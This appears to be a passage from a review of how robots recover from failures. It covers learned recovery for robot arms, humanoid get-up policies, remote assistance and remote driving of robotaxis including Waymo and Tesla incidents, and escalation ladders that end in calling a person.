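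Learned recovery works best for failures that the robot can practise many times, either in an accurate simulator or with objects that can safely be dropped. It also needs a detector that stops the robot while it can still recover. For tasks where a recovery policy is too hard to learn, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could trigger a call to a human supervisor instead. This might have prevented many of the violations in their simulated block task, where the critic usually detected the danger. It would not have prevented any of those on the real robot, because the critic never detected the danger there.

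## Recovery skills of today's manipulators and walking robots

A fall is one of the easiest failures to practise in simulation, and two-legged robots on open ground now get up almost every time. Robot arms recover much less reliably. Most new ones run on vision-language-action models, which learn mainly from successful demonstrations and recover from only a small share of their errors.

### Why an arm repeats a movement that has just failed

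*LIBERO-RECOVER* describes a run in which a simulated arm missed a black bowl but still moved its empty gripper to the plate, because in the demonstrations the gripper moved there after closing.

A model controlling a robot arm can keep repeating a missed grasp because it typically receives only the current camera images, the arm's position and the instruction, with no record of the miss. When the arm returns to roughly where it started, the model gets roughly the same input and produces roughly the same movement.

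Repetition can still work if the object hasn't moved, because small differences between attempts may turn a miss into a grasp. It rarely works once the scene has changed. In other runs, a moka pot had fallen on its side and the arm kept reaching for it as if it were upright. A bowl blocked the way to a wine bottle, and the arm reached for the bottle anyway, hit the bowl and left the scene worse. Extra time doesn't help much either. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, doubled the time limit on a set of long simulated tasks, and the success rates of three models rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

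### Four levels of recovery

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best models now score close to 100%. To build a recovery test from it, *LIBERO-RECOVER* ran several models on 130 of its tasks and collected their failures. It used a vision-language model to find the moment in each video when the run went wrong, and retrieved the positions of the robot and the objects from the simulator. This produced 2,178 starting points for recovery, all from errors that models made without anyone disturbing the scene.

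The table averages the results of six models over four groups of tasks. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores of any model on any group.

| Level | What the robot has to do | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retry an action, such as a missed grasp on a bowl that hasn't moved | 33% | 7–57% |
| 2 | Change the action, because the object has shifted but is still usable | 22% | 4–42% |
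| 3 | Restore the object first, for example by setting a displaced bowl right | 14% | 4–35% |
| 4 | Clear away something else that now blocks the task | 3% | 0–12% |

On the largest group, LIBERO-100, all six models scored zero at level 4. The level 1 result is more surprising, because the scene has barely changed. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the six, completes 97.1% of ordinary LIBERO tasks, but its best level 1 score was 56.9%. The arm's position is probably part of the reason, since after a miss the hand may be tilted or stretched out in a way that never occurs in the demonstrations.

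Some of the scores may be wrong. OpenVLA-OFT and another model, π0, have identical results at every level of LIBERO-100, which looks like a copying error. The other four models also do far worse at level 4 than at level 1, so the overall decline doesn't depend on those entries.

An obvious remedy is to include recoveries in the training demonstrations. Four people steered the simulated arm through 3,184 recoveries, and the researchers retrained two models on data in which recoveries made up 40% of the frames. Average recovery success rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0% to 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. (The paper's text gives OpenVLA-OFT's starting point as 20.8%, which would nearly double the gain, but the figures in its table average 23.0%.) Success on ordinary tasks hardly changed, even though many ordinary runs fail because of the kind of error the new data covered.

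Recovery also improved when the models received new images more often. A vision-language-action model usually outputs a batch of movements, and the arm carries them out before the model receives new images. Recovery success fell as the batches grew from four movements to 32. At 20 movements a second, a batch of four takes 0.2 seconds, while a batch of 32 leaves the arm acting on old images for 1.6 seconds. Shorter batches require more computation because the model has to run more often.

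### Recovery rates on a real arm

Yu and Qiu also counted recoveries in their trials with the SO-101 arm. ACT, the imitation-only network, recovered in 2 of 31 chances (6%). Among the vision-language-action models, SmolVLA recovered in 1 of 31 (3%), Wall-X in 8 of 39 (21%) and π0.5 in 8 of 26 (31%). Wall-X and π0.5 also completed just over half of their trials, compared with about a third for ACT and SmolVLA.

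Recovery also varied by task. Across all four networks, the arm recovered in 11 of 62 chances while packing snacks into a box, but in only 1 of 39 while sorting blocks by colour.

These rates depend on what the researchers counted as a chance to recover. ACT failed all 20 colour-sorting trials, but they counted only seven chances for it to recover. If the other failed trials had counted, its rate would have been even lower. With so few events, the difference between Wall-X and π0.5 could also be luck.

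### Returning the arm to a familiar position

If an unfamiliar arm position causes part of the problem, moving the arm back should help. Landeg and Tambe's method, Backtrack, does this without retraining the model. A small added network uses the model's internal signals to estimate the probability that the run will fail. When the estimate passes a threshold, such as 99%, a controller pauses the model, reverses the arm's recent movements and then lets the model try again.

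The controller reverses the movements the arm made, which may differ from the ones the model commanded. Suppose the model commanded the hand to move down five centimetres, but the table stopped it after two. Reversing the command would raise the hand three centimetres too high. If the arm retreats past the point where it grasped an object, the gripper opens again.

With Backtrack, success on LIBERO's long tasks rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. This reduced their failures by 19%, 48% and 30%, respectively. Landeg and Tambe used some of the same runs to choose the settings. On the runs they held back, the gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST were about as large, but the gain for π0.5 fell from 1.6 percentage points to 0.7.

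A retreat can also spoil a run that was going well. Landeg and Tambe express the overall change in the success rate as

cF − bS

where F and S are the shares of runs that would fail and succeed without help, c is the share of failures that Backtrack rescues, and b is the share of successes that it spoils. On one group of tasks, π0.5 already succeeded 99.2% of the time. Spoiling 1% of those successes would cost more than rescuing every failure could gain. With a threshold of 90% and longer retreats, Backtrack lowered π0.5's success on the long tasks by 1.9 points. Automatic recovery is therefore most useful for a robot that fails often, and for a reliable one it needs a very accurate alarm.

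The alarm also needs a lot of data. SmolVLA's version was trained on 20,000 runs, 3,464 of them failures, and collecting that many on a real arm would take a huge effort. Landeg and Tambe tested Backtrack only in simulation. Backtrack doesn't put objects back where they were, and the returning arm may push them further away.

### Giving the model a familiar target

In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) change the model's target without first repositioning the arm. Their method, B2FF, works with models that generate an image of how the scene should look a little later, then generate movements to get there. After a failure, such a model has to generate this image from an unfamiliar scene, and the image may lead to the wrong movements.

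B2FF therefore has the model generate a chain of 12 future images before the arm moves, while the scene is still normal. After a failure, a small network chooses one of up to five images from around the current point in the task, and the model generates movements towards it. Choosing an earlier image makes the arm go back a step, while a later one lets it skip ahead. To train this network, the researchers simulated each choice from the same failure and recorded which ones led to success. Choosing the image most similar to the current scene worked less well.

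In simulation, the researchers shifted the gripper, moved the object or knocked it over. The unmodified model completed 56.3% of these runs. B2FF completed 74.0% when the researchers told it when the disturbance occurred, but 64.4% when it had to detect the failure itself, which is less than half the gain. On a real arm, B2FF succeeded in 61.1% of 90 disturbed trials, also better than the unmodified model. The tests excluded failures the arm could not physically undo, such as an object falling out of reach.

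Shin and colleagues also retrained the model directly on their recovery runs in three ways, all of which made it worse. On one group of tasks, success after a disturbance fell from 52.5% to between 25.0% and 48.3%, and success on the ordinary versions fell from 93.2% to between 66% and 79%. As in the LEAF tests, more failure data didn't automatically improve recovery.

### Telling the model when to correct itself

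Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, retrain the model too, but they also give it an explicit signal to use what it has learned. The method has four steps:

1. The robot attempts a task 100 times, and the software measures how far off each failed grasp or placement was.
2. The researchers generate new failures with similar errors and record short demonstrations of how to correct them. The model trains on these alongside ordinary demonstrations.
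3. During a task, a separate program uses the cameras to estimate the positions of the gripper, the object and its destination in three dimensions. It checks them at critical moments, such as when the gripper closes.
4. If something is out of place, the program changes the model's instruction from the normal next step to an adjustment or a repeat of the failed step.

Xiao and colleagues tested the training data and the checking program separately on five simulated tasks. With neither, π0 succeeded 31.6% of the time. The checks alone raised this to 35.8%, the recovery data alone to 40.8%, and both together to 54.8%. This may explain the small gains in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, where the models learned how to recover but received no signal that recovery was needed.

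Demonstrations based on the robot's own errors led to a 56.6% success rate on another set of tasks, compared with 44.4% when the researchers drew errors at random from the same range. On four real tasks with a pair of SO-101 arms, the full method raised π0's success rate from 30.8% to 50.0%, with 100 trials per task.

Most attempts at harder recoveries still fail. Xiao and colleagues also built a test that starts from failures, and compared π0 with and without the checking program, using the same recovery data. For failures that usually need one correction, such as a misplaced object, the checks raised the recovery rate from 38.8% to 57.2%, though more than half of that gain came from one task, lifting a pot. When an object had tipped over or something else occupied its destination, the rate rose only from 15.8% to 21.2%.

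### Training a robot to get up

Walking robots were once generally unable to get up after a fall. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, robots had to open doors, turn valves and climb stairs. Many of them fell. Carnegie Mellon University's CHIMP, which had tracks on its arms and legs, was the only robot that fell and got up again without people lifting it.

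For years, engineers wrote get-up motions by hand, but a fixed script works only if the robot lands roughly as they expected. Reinforcement learning can cover many more positions. However, an untrained robot moves randomly and almost never ends up standing, so it gets little reward to learn from. Researchers deal with this by making the task easier at first.

In *HiFAR*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) start many practice attempts partway through the motion, in one of six postures taken from older hand-written routines. This lets the simulated robot learn to finish standing up before it has learned to begin. In the first stage of training, the robot falls only on its front or back and uses only the joints that swing forwards and backwards. The second stage adds sideways hip movement, awkward falls such as landing with crossed legs, and realistic limits on the motors. The network keeps what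 it learned in the first stage because the connections for the extra joints start at zero and so have no effect at first.

*ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pulls its simulated robot upwards by the head during training. The pull starts at 400 newtons, over half the weight of the 64.5-kilogram robot, and shrinks to nothing once the robot succeeds more than 80% of the time. The robot trained this way was practising without the pull after about 1,900 rounds. When trained without the pull from the start, it took about 16,900 rounds just to reach 80% success. A full run of 20,000 rounds used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, which together gained about 15 months of experience.

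Their policy also earns rewards for moving like a person. The researchers first had to correct the human recordings, because a human motion copied directly onto the robot's body often puts a hand or foot through the floor. Without these examples, a policy trained only on rewards for walking and raising the torso never got the robot up in tests that began after it had fallen and come to rest.

Researchers vary the simulation to prepare a policy for hardware, so that the policy can't rely on exact details. Chen and colleagues changed the torso's mass by up to 20%, altered the floor's friction and springiness, and pushed the robot at random. Fu and colleagues also measured the real motors and built their behaviour into the simulator. They ran the trained policy on the robot with no further learning.

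The results are much better than those from 2015. Chen and colleagues report that their real robot, the 1.18-metre Booster T1, recovers from many kinds of falls with a high success rate. In simulation, it got up from its front and its back in every standard trial, and in every trial where it was pushed with 150 newtons partway through. ReLoco's real robot, the 1.70-metre Tiangong 3.0, took an average of 2.64 seconds to get up over 30 trials. It was fastest from its back, at 2.07 seconds, and slowest from its front, at 3.04.

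These times cover only successful recoveries, though. The researchers kicked the standing robot 47 times. It stayed up five times and fell and got up 34 times. The other eight kicks triggered the robot's hardware protection, which ended the attempt. The policy hadn't failed to get the robot up in those eight cases, but an owner would still have had a robot on the floor. If those eight count as failures, the robot recovered in 34 of 42 cases, or 81%.

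The same policy controls walking and running, so the robot can go back to what it was doing. In each of four trials, a kick knocked the robot down while it was moving, and it got up and carried on.

### Getting up under a table

A fallen robot can get up more easily on open floor than under an obstacle. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to handle the harder case, where it must first make room by crawling out or pushing the obstacle aside. During training, the robot earned a reward whenever it reduced the overlap between its body and a plate above it. In simulations with a plate that could only move up and down, the robot recovered in 88.5% of trials when trained with this reward and in 18.9% when trained without it.

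Policies trained without obstacles did badly under the same plate. HoST, a get-up policy from 2025, stood up in 98.7% of simulated trials on clear ground but in only 59.8% under the plate. The comparison tests whether HoST's skill carries over to obstacles it never practised with, not which training method is better.

Lu and colleagues tested the physical robot on flat ground and in seven obstacle scenes. It stood up in all 20 attempts on flat ground and in 95 of 150 under obstacles.

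| Obstacle | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long wooden box | 12 of 14 | 86% |
| Loose planks on a block | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Table | 27 of 35 | 77% |
| Movable board | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| Equipment case | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Pile of timber | 19 of 33 | 58% |
| Board on a ladder | 7 of 29 | 24% |

The ladder was the hardest because it trapped the robot's arms. As the robot pushed up against the board, an arm could slip between two rungs and catch at the forearm. The robot then either lifted the ladder as it rose or got stuck. The policy had trained with only a single plate, and it has no cameras or touch sensors to detect a rung.

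### Why getting up is easier than restoring a scene

The ladder results help to explain why walking robots are ahead of arms in recovery. A robot getting up on open ground always has the same goal, which is to raise its head to a certain height, keep its torso upright and put weight on both feet. Its software can score every movement by how much closer it brings the robot to that goal. An arm's goal changes with each instruction, and at level 3 or 4 the arm also has to work out an intermediate goal for itself, such as moving the bowl before reaching for the bottle.

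A fallen robot can also sense nearly everything it needs for recovery. The policies in HiFAR, ReLoco and ROOF use only joint positions and speeds, the robot's rotation, the direction of gravity and their own previous commands, plus the commanded walking speed in ReLoco. An arm, by contrast, has to use cameras to find a displaced cup, which may be behind a box.

Falls are also easier to simulate than manipulation failures. Engineers know a robot's dimensions and weight precisely, and a hard floor is simple to model, while contact with household objects is much harder. A failed attempt to get up also usually leaves the robot on the floor, where it can try again, whereas a failed grasp may knock the object out of reach.

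Backtrack relies on the same difference, since it restores only the arm, which the robot controls. A walking robot loses much of its advantage once it also has to deal with objects.

### Standing up isn't always safe

A robot can count as recovered even if it got up in a way that would be dangerous near people. In ROOF's tests, an attempt succeeds if the robot stands within 20 seconds and stays up for three more. It may still be touching the obstacle, and the test sets no limit on how hard it pushed. In training, the penalty for pushing hard on the plate starts only at 300 newtons, about the weight of a 30-kilogram object. ReLoco's rewards directly penalise contact by body parts other than the feet, but only while the robot is upright, because it has to lean on its hands and arms to get up. They don't distinguish between a forearm that supports the robot and one that strikes somebody's leg.

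Fast recoveries can be more forceful. In simulated tests by Fu and colleagues, HoST got up from random positions in 99.9% of trials and took 1.57 seconds on average, compared with 98.3% and 2.02 seconds for ReLoco. HoST would therefore rank first on success rate and speed, but its joints did about 3.5 times as much mechanical work as ReLoco's, and their peak torque averaged 400 newton-metres, the most the simulator allowed.

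The robot that tipped an equipment case off itself could push just as hard against a person bending over to help, because its policy cannot distinguish a person from a case. A fallen robot near people should therefore stay down until a person or a separate sensor confirms that the space around it is clear.

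## Hand control to a remote person

A person can check a fallen robot remotely. Companies that run robotaxis, delivery robots and warehouse arms use remote operators to help their robots.

Supporters of remote control argue that people can understand situations that programmers did not foresee. A police officer may wave traffic onto the wrong side of the road, or a warehouse arm may fail to detect where one black plastic bag ends and the next begins. Most people can resolve such problems in seconds, and one remote operator can help a car in Austin and then another in Phoenix without travelling.

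A collision in Santa Monica shows remote help working well. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that a Waymo robotaxi braked from 17 mph but hit a student, who fell and then walked to the kerb. The car stopped in its lane. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services before directing the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came. The Cruise car, by contrast, pulled forward before anyone had checked the scene.

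Waymo also relies on remote staff in construction zones. In June 2026 it began fixing a fault in how its cars handled these zones on freeways. According to its filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the fix combined new software with more capacity for remote assistance when a car enters such a zone.

### Who controls the motion

In remote monitoring, a person watches the camera images and vehicle data while the robot controls its own movement. An operator might watch a robotaxi edge past a fire engine without intervening. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a precondition for the other modes, since an operator has to see the situation before helping.

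In remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice, and the robot still plans and carries out the movement. The Waymo agent who directed the car to the kerb in Santa Monica was assisting it. A warehouse worker who clicks on the parcel a robot arm should pick up is also assisting.

In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. Vay, a German company, uses remote drivers to bring rental cars to customers. The equivalent for a robot arm is teleoperation, in which a person directly controls how its hand or joints move.

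Some commands fall between these modes. An operator may order a car to stop, allow it to continue, or sound its horn. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues call these commands remote intervention because the operator overrides the software without steering (*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, 2025).

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in a letter that it had never used remote driving, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo's agents give advice, which the car's software can reject. In rare cases, specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo had used this function only in training. Tesla, by contrast, lets remote staff drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort, according to a news report carried by techyes.

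### A takeover, step by step

Suppose a fallen branch blocks a robotaxi's lane, and the only way round it crosses a solid line. Wolf and colleagues set out a sequence that would apply here:

1. The car stops and its software requests help. A fleet manager who notices something odd can also call in an operator. If neither the software nor the manager notices the problem, no request goes out.
2. An operator connects to the car. If the network is too poor, the car stays where it is, possibly in the way of traffic.
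3. The operator builds up a picture of the scene from video, vehicle data and a map. Operators join partway through, so they may not know what happened before the car stopped.
4. The operator decides whether the car can continue as planned, needs a different manoeuvre, or should stay put until someone reaches it. A wrong decision can turn a harmless stop into a dangerous movement.
5. The operator sends a command, such as permission to cross the line. By then, an oncoming car may have appeared. An assisted car can still detect it and wait, but a remotely driven car may depend on the operator to notice.
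6. The car drives on by itself while the operator watches, and then the operator disconnects. If the operator leaves too early, the car may get into trouble again with nobody watching.

The third step takes so much attention that Wolf and colleagues separate the job of fleet manager, who watches many cars, from that of operator, who deals with one at a time.

The sequence is based on earlier research and discussions among experts, and it still needs testing on real roads. It also assumes that the car always reaches its stopped state safely, which Koopman disputes.

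### What delay does to steering

Waymo (2026) reports a median one-way delay between its cars and its remote agents of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. With a remote driver, the picture would have to reach the driver and the command would have to travel back. If both directions took equally long, the total delay would be about 300 or 500 milliseconds, plus the driver's reaction time. The table shows how far a vehicle travels in that time.

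| Speed | In 100 ms | In 300 ms | In 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph (3 km/h) | 9 cm | 27 cm | 45 cm |
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 45 cm | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 1.1 m | 3.4 m | 5.6 m |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 2.9 m | 8.7 m | 14.5 m |

These figures use medians, so half of all messages would take longer.

Delay also makes steering harder. The driver turns the wheel, sees no effect, turns it further, and then has to correct for turning too far. In *Teleoperation*, a simulator study with 28 people, Neumeier and colleagues (2019) found that even a delay of about 300 milliseconds made people drive worse.

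In the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan found that people operating a remote hand with a delay of a second or more did not move it continuously. They made a small movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next one. This method is slow, but it works for an arm beside a table or a car at walking pace on an empty road. It does not work for a car in moving traffic.

A predictive display can compensate for part of the delay. The software takes the robot's last known position and speed, adds the commands already on their way, and draws an outline on the video where the robot should be by now. For a car moving at 25 mph with half a second of delay, the outline would be 5.6 metres ahead of the car's position in the video. Around 1990, researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did this for robot arms with a "phantom robot" drawn over the delayed image. The method predicts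 the robot's own motion well because the software has the commands, but it can't show anything that changed after the latest image was sent, such as a child stepping into the road.

Delay matters much less when a remote person advises a car than when they steer it. If an agent's message that a lane is closed arrives half a second late, a stopped car waits half a second longer. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that the delays reported by seven companies varied, and that each company seemed to be setting its own limit on acceptable delay.

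### What the operator can't see or feel

A remote operator sees only what the cameras cover. Flat, compressed video makes it hard to judge small gaps, and a low object beside a wheel may be out of view. A driver in the car can feel a tyre touch a kerb or the car tilt on a slope, and can get out and look.

Remote operators of robot arms face a similar problem because they usually can't feel contact. The clear lid in the LEAF tests, which the models had to find by touch, might well fool a person with only the camera images. The arm would have to measure the force on its gripper and relay it to the operator, either as a number on the screen or as resistance in the controls.

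Remote operators do better when software handles the arm's fine movements. In *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping* (2012), Leeper and colleagues had 48 people use a mouse and screen to make a real robot pick up objects. Some steered the hand directly, while others adjusted or approved grasps that the software had planned. People picked up more objects and caused fewer unwanted collisions when the software handled more of the task. The experiment didn't test recovery from errors, but the same division of labour suits it, because a person is good at noticing that a cup has rolled behind a box and the software can measure how far to move the fingers.

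A remote person can act only through the robot's body, so if an object lands out of the arm's reach, someone on site still has to fetch it.

### When the link fails

A lost connection is especially dangerous when the robot is a moving car. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that reaches a construction site its software can't handle, so a remote operator guides it in. When the link fails halfway through, the car has to rely on that same software.

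In an earlier simulation study, some of the same researchers judged braking in a straight line to be an unsafe fallback on an urban road with another vehicle following. BSI Flex 1886, a British guidance standard, likewise describes such a stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

In May 2026 Brettin and colleagues proposed a stricter condition for remote control. An operator may assist or drive a car only where the car can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself, without the link. They suggest a separate system whose only purpose is to stop the car safely. That system would need to detect its surroundings and choose a path, but it wouldn't have to find a way through the construction site. Before the car left the area where this system worked, it would have to stop or hand control back to its normal driving software.

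Other proposals for reducing the danger include planning routes through areas with good reception, driving more slowly when the signal weakens, and keeping enough clear space ahead to brake. These measures are useful, but a company can't guarantee that a mobile network it doesn't own will work. Under the new proposal, a lost connection would interrupt the trip without making the car unsafe, so the network would no longer have to meet the strictest safety requirements.

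Under such a rule, remote operators could no longer rescue a car from every situation. A car may be unable to stop safely by itself in the places where it most needs a person, such as a chaotic construction site. Brettin and colleagues accept this limit, though they suggest that emergencies and natural disasters might justify exceptions. One of the researchers works at Vay, which would be subject to the rule.

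The proposal is still a concept with a worked example. Its success depends on whether stopping safely in a difficult place is much easier than driving through it. Stopping is probably much easier at walking pace, where a car can stop within a metre or so, but on a motorway even a stopping system has to find somewhere to stop. The proposal also protects only against losing control of the car. If the link works but the operator makes a mistake, the stopping system may not intervene.

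### "No" to a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

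Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the agent replied. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause and doesn't explain why the agent answered as they did.

The car had stopped correctly, then moved off after receiving a wrong answer. Waymo's software can reject advice, but it didn't reject this answer. Remote assistance in general has this weakness. A car often requests help because its software is uncertain, so it may have little basis for overruling the reply.

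The agent's wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have made it wait a little longer than necessary. A company could allow for this difference by having a second agent confirm any answer that would let a car proceed near a possible school bus, or by keeping the car stopped until its own sensors no longer detect a bus with its signals on.

Remote staff weren't responsible for every such case. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 because of a software fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. According to the report, all the affected cars had received new software by that December, a month before the agent's wrong answer. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo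 vehicles over the same problem, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

### Five crashes under remote drivers

US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Tesla's reports include five in which a remote operator was driving. Tesla originally kept its crash descriptions secret, and two of the five became known when it released them in May 2026 (Electrek, *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*). Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers the third, and Lambert's *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (2026) covers the two most recent.

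| Date and place | What the operator was doing | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Moving a car that wouldn't proceed | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Helping with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Getting the car out of a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Driving between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
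| August 2026, Austin | Driving between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

The crash into the fence caused a minor injury, and the other four only damaged property. In the first two cases, a safety monitor was in the car and had asked for the remote help.

These reports show that a person was steering, but not why the person hit something. Delay alone seems unlikely to explain the slowest crash, because a car at 0.4 mph moves about nine centimetres in half a second, although that could matter in a very tight gap. Poor camera coverage or a misjudgement could also explain it. The low speeds limited the damage.

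Lambert writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the takeovers that went well. Tesla hasn't disclosed how many there were, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Axios reports that none of the seven companies Markey questioned revealed how often its remote staff step in. Remote drivers also tend to get the hardest situations. In the analyst's newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) points out that in four of the five cases the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself.

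The newsletter also found no crash under a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Waymo says it doesn't drive its cars remotely, so this is expected in its case. The lack of such crashes doesn't prove that advice is safer overall, because wrong advice can cause a dangerous movement without a crash, as it did in Austin. Searching the reports by category would also miss some cases, because Tesla marked a remote operator as the driver in only three of the five. The other two can be identified only from the written descriptions.

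### Legal duties of remote operators

California's rules for testing driverless cars, first adopted in 2018, require the remote operator to hold the right class of driving licence and be able to talk to passengers. The company must monitor the car and its communication link, and train its operators. Since July 2026, another state law has required companies to staff a telephone line for emergency crews and fit each driverless car with a two-way voice link. The remote staff must have the authority to immobilise the car or move it when an emergency official tells them to.

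German law describes the job in the most detail. It requires a "technical supervisor" for each self-driving vehicle, who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take any steps needed for road safety. Brettin and colleagues add that the supervisor has to assess the situation after such a stop, which is similar to the human check Koopman wants after a crash.

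When Wolf and colleagues adapted their sequence to German law in 2025, they removed remote driving because it was still illegal. A separate German ordinance has allowed it since December 2025, in approved areas with adequate network coverage. The vehicle must be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the ordinance doesn't specify in detail how. It also doesn't explicitly address cars that normally drive themselves, so robotaxi companies have little guidance on whether a remote person may drive a stuck car.

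In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places the main duty on companies. When nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving it, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Much of the detail depends on further regulations, and the government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. BSI Flex 1886, which is voluntary guidance, is more specific about lost connections. It calls for enough self-driving ability on board to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when the connection weakens or fails.

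## Try automatic recovery first and call a person last

The fifth answer is to combine recovery methods. The robot starts with the response that takes the least time and effort and might work, moves to a more demanding one if the failure persists, and calls a person when it runs out of options. Engineers call this an escalation ladder. For example, a robot that fails to pick up a cup can try a second grasp in a few seconds, but that won't help if a box is in the way. A remote person can work out how to move the box but may take minutes to connect. The robot can then train on what the person did, so that it needs less help next time.

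The quickest response isn't always the best one to try first. Suppose response A takes time a and works with probability p, while response B takes time b and works with probability q. Starting with A takes a + (1 − p)b on average, and starting with B takes b + (1 − q)a. A should therefore go first when

a/p < b/q

Dividing each response's duration by its success rate gives 50 seconds for a five-second pause that works 10% of the time, and 25 seconds for a 20-second retrieval that works 80% of the time. The robot should try the retrieval first because its ratio is lower. This rule assumes that a failed response doesn't affect the next one's chance of success.

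### Pause, shift, restart

Santhanam and colleagues built a series of recovery steps that starts when the image from the arm's wrist camera differs too much from images of normal runs. The arm first pauses for four or five seconds, in case a hand or another obstruction goes away. If the alarm continues, the arm moves about two centimetres at random, which also helps with false alarms because it gives the camera a slightly different view. As a last step, the arm abandons the attempt and restarts from a position similar to ones that have led to success before.

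The researchers tested this on a real robot arm reaching for a door handle, and they either blocked its view or started it off course. The arm failed all 20 trials without recovery and succeeded in 15 with it.

| Step | Times used | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 |
| Small random movement | 45 | 3 |
| Restart from a promising position | 42 | 9 |

The pauses added up to about 72 seconds per success. By the rule above, restarting should come first if it takes less than about 15 seconds. This is a rough estimate, because the arm restarted only after the other steps had failed, and false alarms from blurred images inflated all three counts.

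In a second test, a general-purpose model had to put a toy apple in a bowl while experimenters disturbed it. It succeeded in 15 of 25 trials with the ladder and 12 of 25 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The experimenters removed each disturbance after five to eight seconds, so a pause of four or five seconds would often have ended before the disturbance was gone.

Recovery steps count towards a limit on the whole attempt, so the arm can't keep trying forever. None of these steps calls a person, so the attempt ends when it reaches the limit. Recovery also doesn't start if the detector misses a problem. Most of the remaining door failures happened this way, with the arm hitting the handle.

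### Where to start on the ladder

A fixed order wastes time on steps that can't work, such as pausing after a cup has fallen over. *FLARE* (2026) describes an arm with two learned responses. It retries after a loose grasp or a small deviation, and it runs a reset skill after an object has tipped over or moved. If one object blocks another, the reset deals with the obstacle first, so the arm opens the lid of a coffee machine before it touches the capsule jammed underneath. Average success across its tasks was 84.0%, but *FLARE* leaves out objects that have fallen on the floor or are too large for the gripper to turn, which are the cases where a robot most needs a person.

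*RegenHarness* (2026) gives each kind of failure its own sequence of recovery steps. If the robot can't find an object, it looks again and then changes its view. If it isn't making progress, it revises part of its plan and then switches to another skill. If an action is unsafe, it goes straight to stopping safely and calling a person. This last rule matters most after an incident, because a car that has just hit someone shouldn't try other fixes first.

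### Recova

In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a recovery process that escalates from automatic repair to human rescue to retraining. They tested it on two-armed robots that packed a pencil box, stacked rings on a peg, and drew or discarded mahjong tiles.

Recova has two separate policies, both based on π0.5. The task policy receives the task instruction, while the recovery policy receives only a repair instruction, such as "push the stuck ring down". The robot can therefore use the same repair in any task where that failure occurs.

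A language model that writes and runs code develops the first repairs in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workstation. It builds the twin from camera recordings, adjusting the objects' positions and contact properties until a replayed movement matches the real images. The model then attempts the task in the twin, diagnoses its failures and writes programs to correct them. It developed 25 recovery skills for the four tasks, and successful runs provided the first training data for both policies.

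On the real robots, a vision-language model acts as the runtime monitor:

1. It checks every 20 seconds whether the task is complete and every 10 seconds whether the robot needs help.
2. If the robot has stalled but the scene is intact, a person demonstrates the task. If something is out of place, the monitor names a repair.
3. If the recovery policy has trained on that repair, it gets one attempt of up to 50 seconds.
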